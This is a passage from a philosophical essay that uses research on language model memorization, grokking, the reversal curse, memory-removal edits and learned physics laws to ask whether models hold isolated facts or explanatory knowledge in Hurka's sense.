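Whether actual models are closer to the first or the second model imagined at the start depends on how much they have memorized and how much of it they can explain. Researchers have measured memorization fairly precisely but have found it harder to tell when a model is using a general principle. None of them set out to test Hurka's condition, on which a truth earns extra credit when its knower has used it to explain others, so applying that condition to their results takes some interpretation.

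### How many facts fit in a model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small models by training them on sequences of 64 symbols, each chosen at random from a set of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each symbol carries 11 bits of information and each sequence carries 704. No rule connects one symbol to the next, so a model can improve its predictions only by memorizing.

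The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters, or weights. They memorized small sets of sequences completely. As the sets grew, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes two similar estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented facts instead of random symbols and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

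These figures suggest that trivia takes up little room in a large model. If a village's population takes about 10 bits to record, a million populations take 10 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 5 million parameters, less than a thousandth of an 8-billion-parameter model. The true number must be higher, because the model also has to recognize each village's name. Still, the worry that trivia displaces something better seems less serious for a million villages than for all of Wikidata.

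Extra computation doesn't seem to let a language model store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares an ordinary model with one that has the same number of parameters but runs its layers four times. After training on invented biographies, the two models had stored almost the same amount of information.

In Hurka's formula, V = n + e, *n* stands for the truths known and *e* for the explanations. Everything the models learned from random symbols would count towards *n* and not *e*, because no symbol explains any other. The experiment comes close to producing the first of the two imagined models, though on a small scale and with facts that mean even less.

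### Tests of obscure facts

Capacity limits what a model can store, but a model may not be able to recall everything it has stored. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduces a test of 1,000 short factual questions, which models answer without search or other tools. When the test came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, ahead of the more recent GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so a newer model doesn't necessarily recall more.

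*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a harder test, which also penalizes wrong answers. The most accurate models at its launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each answered 39% of the questions correctly. The test's hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. This was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, so Grok 4 answered about 39% of all the questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Models released since then may well do better.

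Under the simple scoring rule for true and false beliefs, GPT-5's beliefs about such questions would make it worse off on balance if each of these answers expressed a belief and an error were more than about 0.8 times as bad as a truth is good. But many of the wrong answers may be guesses that express no belief.

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares models' answers with and without reasoning beforehand, and counts a question as answered if any one of several attempts is right. Reasoning raised every model's score on every set of questions, and helped weaker models more. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes a test meant to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. Its questions vary in how much of the source text they supply, how closely they repeat its wording, and whether they ask about a relation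 forwards or in reverse.

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact without explaining it. Someone trying to remember a person's name may go through the alphabet until a letter sounds right, but the alphabet doesn't explain why the person has that name. A model with a perfect score on these tests would therefore have a high *n*, but its *e* could still be zero.

### From memorizing sums to computing them

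A network can also move from memorizing answers to working them out by a rule. The clearest examples involve modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, but the clock can have any number of hours. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. In some cases, the network gets all the training sums right long before it learns to do the others. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

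Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and to add them by rotating around a circle, using trigonometric identities such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Although the network's improvement on new sums looked sudden, it had built up this method gradually while still relying on memorized answers. It got rid of the memorized answers later.

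This is much better evidence of a general rule than a high test score, because the researchers found the rule in the network's weights. Unlike the shadow rule for flagpoles, it is also a fairly good candidate for an explanation. Rotation shows why 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock, since going around a circle eventually takes you past the starting point.

Even so, the rule would add little to a life on most of the views discussed so far. A clock with 113 hours has 12,769 possible sums. If the network knew them all and had used the rule to explain each one, the rule would score 12,770 by Hurka's simplest arithmetic. But the sums are so alike that a discount for explaining similar things would remove nearly all of this credit. Kauppinen would probably also give little credit to a network that can do nothing else, since clock arithmetic alone is far from a comprehensive model of reality. It is also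 doubtful that such a simple network knows anything.

### Whether facts and rules compete for room

A rule can take up less room than the facts it yields, so a model that runs out of room might have to learn rules. Morris and colleagues looked for this by repeating their experiment with ordinary text. They distinguished what a model has learned about the particular texts in its training data, which they call unintended memorization, from what it has learned about text in general. Their measure is

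unintended memorization = H(*x* | θ) − H(*x* | θ, θ̂)

where *x* is a text, θ is a reference model that stands in for general knowledge, and θ̂ is the model under test. The first term is the number of bits needed to record the text with the help of the reference model, and the second is the number needed with the help of both.

For example, suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 1/1,024 to the correct population of a village, so encoding that number takes 10 bits. If the model under test assigns it a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes 1 bit, and the model under test has memorized 9 bits about the village. Morris and colleagues contrast such cases with a training example that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰. We expect a language model to do simple mathematics, so a right answer doesn't necessarily mean that it memorized that example.

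When the set of training texts was small, the models memorized individual passages. Once the set was too large for a model's capacity, the model memorized less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest this may happen because a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between them. If they are right, particular facts and general patterns compete for capacity, and models tend to favor the facts while they have room for both.

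Lack of room to memorize can't fully explain why networks learn the rule, however. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks on modular division, again holding back half of the examples. For a clock with 113 hours, the networks trained on 6,328 examples, and memorizing the answers takes about 43,000 bits. The networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so they needed about 55,000 parameters to memorize the answers. Many networks larger than this still learned to generalize without any delay. Only even larger networks consistently memorized first.

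Song and Ye explain this as a race between two solutions, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. They measured how long networks took to memorize random answers, and found that this depended on the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. Over the range they tested, the number of passes through the data was roughly

T = 12.07 × e^(11.11*f*)

where *f* is that share and e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the answers would fill half of the capacity, memorizing them takes about 3,100 passes. If they would fill a tenth, it takes about 37. A larger network therefore memorizes the same answers sooner, and above a certain size it does so before it finds the rule.

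The size at which memorizing became faster was a good but inexact predictor of the size at which networks started to memorize first. Song and Ye also used their measurements to predict that no size of network would consistently memorize first on clocks with more than about 168 hours. In tests with 197 and 199 hours, they found no size that did so in all ten runs. However, they timed memorization on random answers, so they had to assume that memorizing answers with a pattern takes about as long.

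For some clocks, including the one with 113 hours, the smallest networks that succeeded had slightly fewer parameters than memorizing the answers would seem to require. These networks had learned something more compact than the list of answers, and they could also produce answers that weren't on the list. This is close to what Wilkenfeld means by understanding as compression.

Large language models can't memorize everything they read. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training data contained 15 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store only about 0.002 bits per token, so it must have learned patterns that many texts share.

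But a widely shared pattern may still be shallow. "Paris is the capital of France" appears in so many texts that a good reference model would predict it. By the measure used here, a model that predicts it equally well has not memorized the sentence, even if it has never used the fact to explain anything. So the distinction between memorization and generalization differs from Hurka's distinction between isolated and explanatory truths. When a model lacks the capacity to store more particular passages, it may replace them with common facts and habits of phrasing as well as with principles.

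### Removing what a model has memorized

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to separate the weights a model uses for recall from those it uses for reasoning. They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model OLMo-2. They estimated how much various small changes to its weights would worsen its predictions, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. Some changes would spoil predictions about many different texts, which suggests that those changes affect something the model uses widely. Others would spoil the recitation of one passage but have little effect on the average.

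Merullo and colleagues then removed components of the second kind from three of the model's 32 layers. The edited model kept much more of its original performance on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
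| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Losing most of its memorized passages did little harm to the model's logical reasoning and even improved some results. The model also remained good at answering questions from a text it was given, but became noticeably worse at answering from memory. This suggests that a model's ability to reason with facts is partly separate from its memory of them.

The result for arithmetic is more surprising. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before the edit, the model calculated that there were 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and added them to get 260. After the edit, it wrote exactly the same steps, including the correct numbers to add, but gave the total as 220.

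One explanation is that the model had memorized many sums. Another is that exact calculation relies on precise mechanisms that few other tasks need, so removing rarely used components damages it. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to know which is right and cite work supporting each. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow tricks, while Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that they use trigonometry to add, much like the network that added by rotation.

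The edit also resembles the removal test that Wilkenfeld's logician suggests. After the edit, the model's accuracy on facts about who runs which company fell by 78%. This isn't a failure of understanding, since nobody could work out a chief executive's name from the principles of economics. But someone who understands addition can work out a forgotten sum in another way, and the edited model often didn't.

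Recall of more common kinds of facts, such as the largest city in a country, hardly declined, probably because these facts depend on components that the model uses for many different texts. This doesn't show that the model understood them better. In Hurka's terms, the experiment shows that a model can reason without many of its stored facts, but not which of those facts, if any, the model has used to explain others.

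### Facts that work in only one direction

Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns in training that Alice's husband is Bob but can't work out that Bob's wife is Alice. They note that many researchers take such failures as a sign that language models memorize facts and miss the rules behind them.

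The name "reversal curse" can mislead. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in a statement doesn't always produce one that follows from it. "Rome is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Rome, so a model that doesn't make that inference is right. The proper test uses a relation with a definite inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of".

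*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) lists some of the ways researchers have since found to reduce the problem, including rearranging the parts of training sentences, using models to write reversed examples, and changing the training method so that direction matters less. Ma and colleagues altered the training data for a billion-parameter language model and raised its success on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50%. The curse therefore isn't an unavoidable result of how these models produce text.

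In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model first memorized facts of the form "X is the mother of Y". It then trained on reversed questions about some of these facts, and learned to answer reversed questions about the others too. With ordinary training, it had got only 1% of these questions right. Memorizing the facts by rote seems to have helped the model use them more flexibly.

Reversing a fact is not a deep achievement. The same marriage makes it true that Alice's husband is Bob and that Bob's wife is Alice, so Hurka would say that knowing both is hardly better than knowing one. But a model that fails to reverse the fact may be making the mistake of Carroll's Tortoise. It may have stored the fact about Alice, and may be able to state that if one person is another's husband then the second is the first's spouse, without combining the two to draw the conclusion.

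The reversal curse is therefore a reason not to give a model credit for every explanation its stored facts could support. The problem seems to concern stored facts more than reasoning. In the same paper on rote learning, a model could combine two related facts with 95% accuracy when both were in its prompt. The present-time view counts only what a truth helps someone understand now, so the model that learned to reverse its facts would deserve credit for any new connections only from the time it could make them.

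### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' orbit model shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without using a general law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then asked whether the network had learned anything about gravity that it could use for another purpose. They gave it 1% of the true gravitational forces on the planets in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², but the formula that best fitted the network's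 predictions for one sample of systems was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

This formula doesn't include distance. Each of five samples gave a different formula, none of them close to Newton's. A much simpler method, given the true masses and positions, recovered Newton's law from all five, so the task was possible.

Under Hurka's condition, the network gets little credit for the law of gravitation, because it didn't use one truth about gravity to account for both orbits and forces, or even for the forces in different samples. Kitcher would say it hadn't internalized Newton's pattern of argument.

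Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. Even when a network got the board wrong, the legal moves on its mistaken board often matched those on the real one. The networks had often learned enough to predict the legal moves, but not the exact board position that explains why those moves are legal.

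Three general language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also took a small test. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times, with the true strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Each model did this for five solar systems, mostly with poor results. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, so they may have been able to state it without applying it. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and someone who understood gravity might also fail to recognize it in an unlabelled column of figures. Newer models might do better.

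Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure. One problem was that the original network received positions as labels for 7,000 small intervals, much like unrelated words. It had to learn from the data which intervals were close together, and did so only roughly. Newton's law depends on distance, so a network that represents space poorly can hardly discover it.

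Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many earlier positions a network could use to make a prediction. When it could use 100, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost exactly from the network's internal activity. When it could use only two, they could instead read the gravitational force almost exactly. They call the first network Keplerian, since Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

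The Keplerian networks made better predictions because fitting a curve to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Training a network only to predict can therefore lead it away from the deeper principle. This supports the earlier suspicion that a model can predict text well without being good at explaining anything.

The Newtonian network is a better candidate for using a general principle. If something pushed the planet into a new orbit, the network's next predictions would presumably still be roughly right, because they depend only on where the planet has just been. But Liu and colleagues gave every simulated star the same mass, so the network couldn't learn how the force changes with the star's mass and would presumably fail for a star twice as heavy. It is somewhere between the builder with his single figure and the astronomer with her formula. Liu and colleagues also note that the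 network only "knows" the force implicitly and can't state Newton's law.

### What success on new problems shows

Language models do more than memorize. Merullo and colleagues say that models' successes on new tasks near the limits of human ability are strong evidence that memorization doesn't completely explain what they do. Some of the clearest cases are in mathematics, where the best models of 2026 can solve hard problems whose solutions were not available to memorize.

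We learn more from such a success than from a correct answer to a question about a village. A model that solves new problems can evidently do more than Kuhn's students, who were stuck on the exercises. If it also writes a correct proof, it has derived one truth from others. If the proof shows why the theorem holds, the model seems to meet Hurka's condition, at least during that conversation.

But solving a problem doesn't show how the model's knowledge is organized. A model might apply a few general principles to many different problems, or it might be good at combining techniques from a vast collection of narrow ones. Both kinds of model could get the same score, and human mathematicians probably do some of each. A proof can also establish a result by checking thousands of cases without showing why they all come out the same way. To find out how a model's knowledge is organized, we would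 need to see which parts of the model contribute to which solutions, as researchers have done for the small network that adds by rotation.

It also matters whether the model finds the relevant principle by itself. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which models attempted scientific problems with and without key facts from a stronger model in the prompt. With the facts, ordinary models improved by at least 20% and did at least 10% better than versions that had extra training in reasoning but didn't have the facts.

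The models may never have stored the facts, or they may have stored them but been unable to retrieve them when they were relevant. In the second case, a model could know a law and reason well, yet still fail to use the law to explain anything. Similarly, a student might be able to solve a problem only once someone told her which law to use. She understands something, but she wasn't making full use of her knowledge of the law.

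### A phone number, a capital, a law and a rule

The evidence of depth is stronger for some pieces of a model's knowledge than for others. It is weakest for something like a telephone number, which a model can recall only by storing it and from which hardly anything else follows. If the reversal curse applies, the model may be able to give a particular plumber's number when asked, but not name the plumber when given the number. Even if it could do both, it would still know only an isolated fact.

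Knowledge of a capital city has a slightly better claim to being deep knowledge. A model that knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can usually say so in many different ways and combine the fact with others, for example to work out which city a diplomat posted to Australia probably lives in. But this flexibility may only reflect how often the fact appears in text, and the editing experiment suggests that common facts can survive for that reason alone. The fact would gain some credit under Hurka's condition if the model had used it to explain why so many embassies are in Canberra, but none of these experiments tests for that.

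A physical law that a model can only recite is harder to classify. Knowing it may count for a good deal on Treanor's view, but Hurka's relative generality and Kauppinen's standard both require more than recitation. By those standards, the law could be worth less to the model than the fact about Canberra. The test with unlabelled forces and the experiment with missing scientific facts both suggest that models may sometimes only be able to recite a law, though neither proves it.

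A rule that a model computes with has the strongest claim to count as deep knowledge, especially if the model can apply it to new cases and researchers can find it in the network. The rule for clock arithmetic meets both conditions but covers a very narrow subject. The Newtonian network is more impressive as physics because it has something like the law of gravitation, though only for stars of one mass. Large language models solve a far wider range of new problems, which is good evidence that they use rules of some kind, but researchers know much less about what those rules are and whether they explain the answers or merely produce them.
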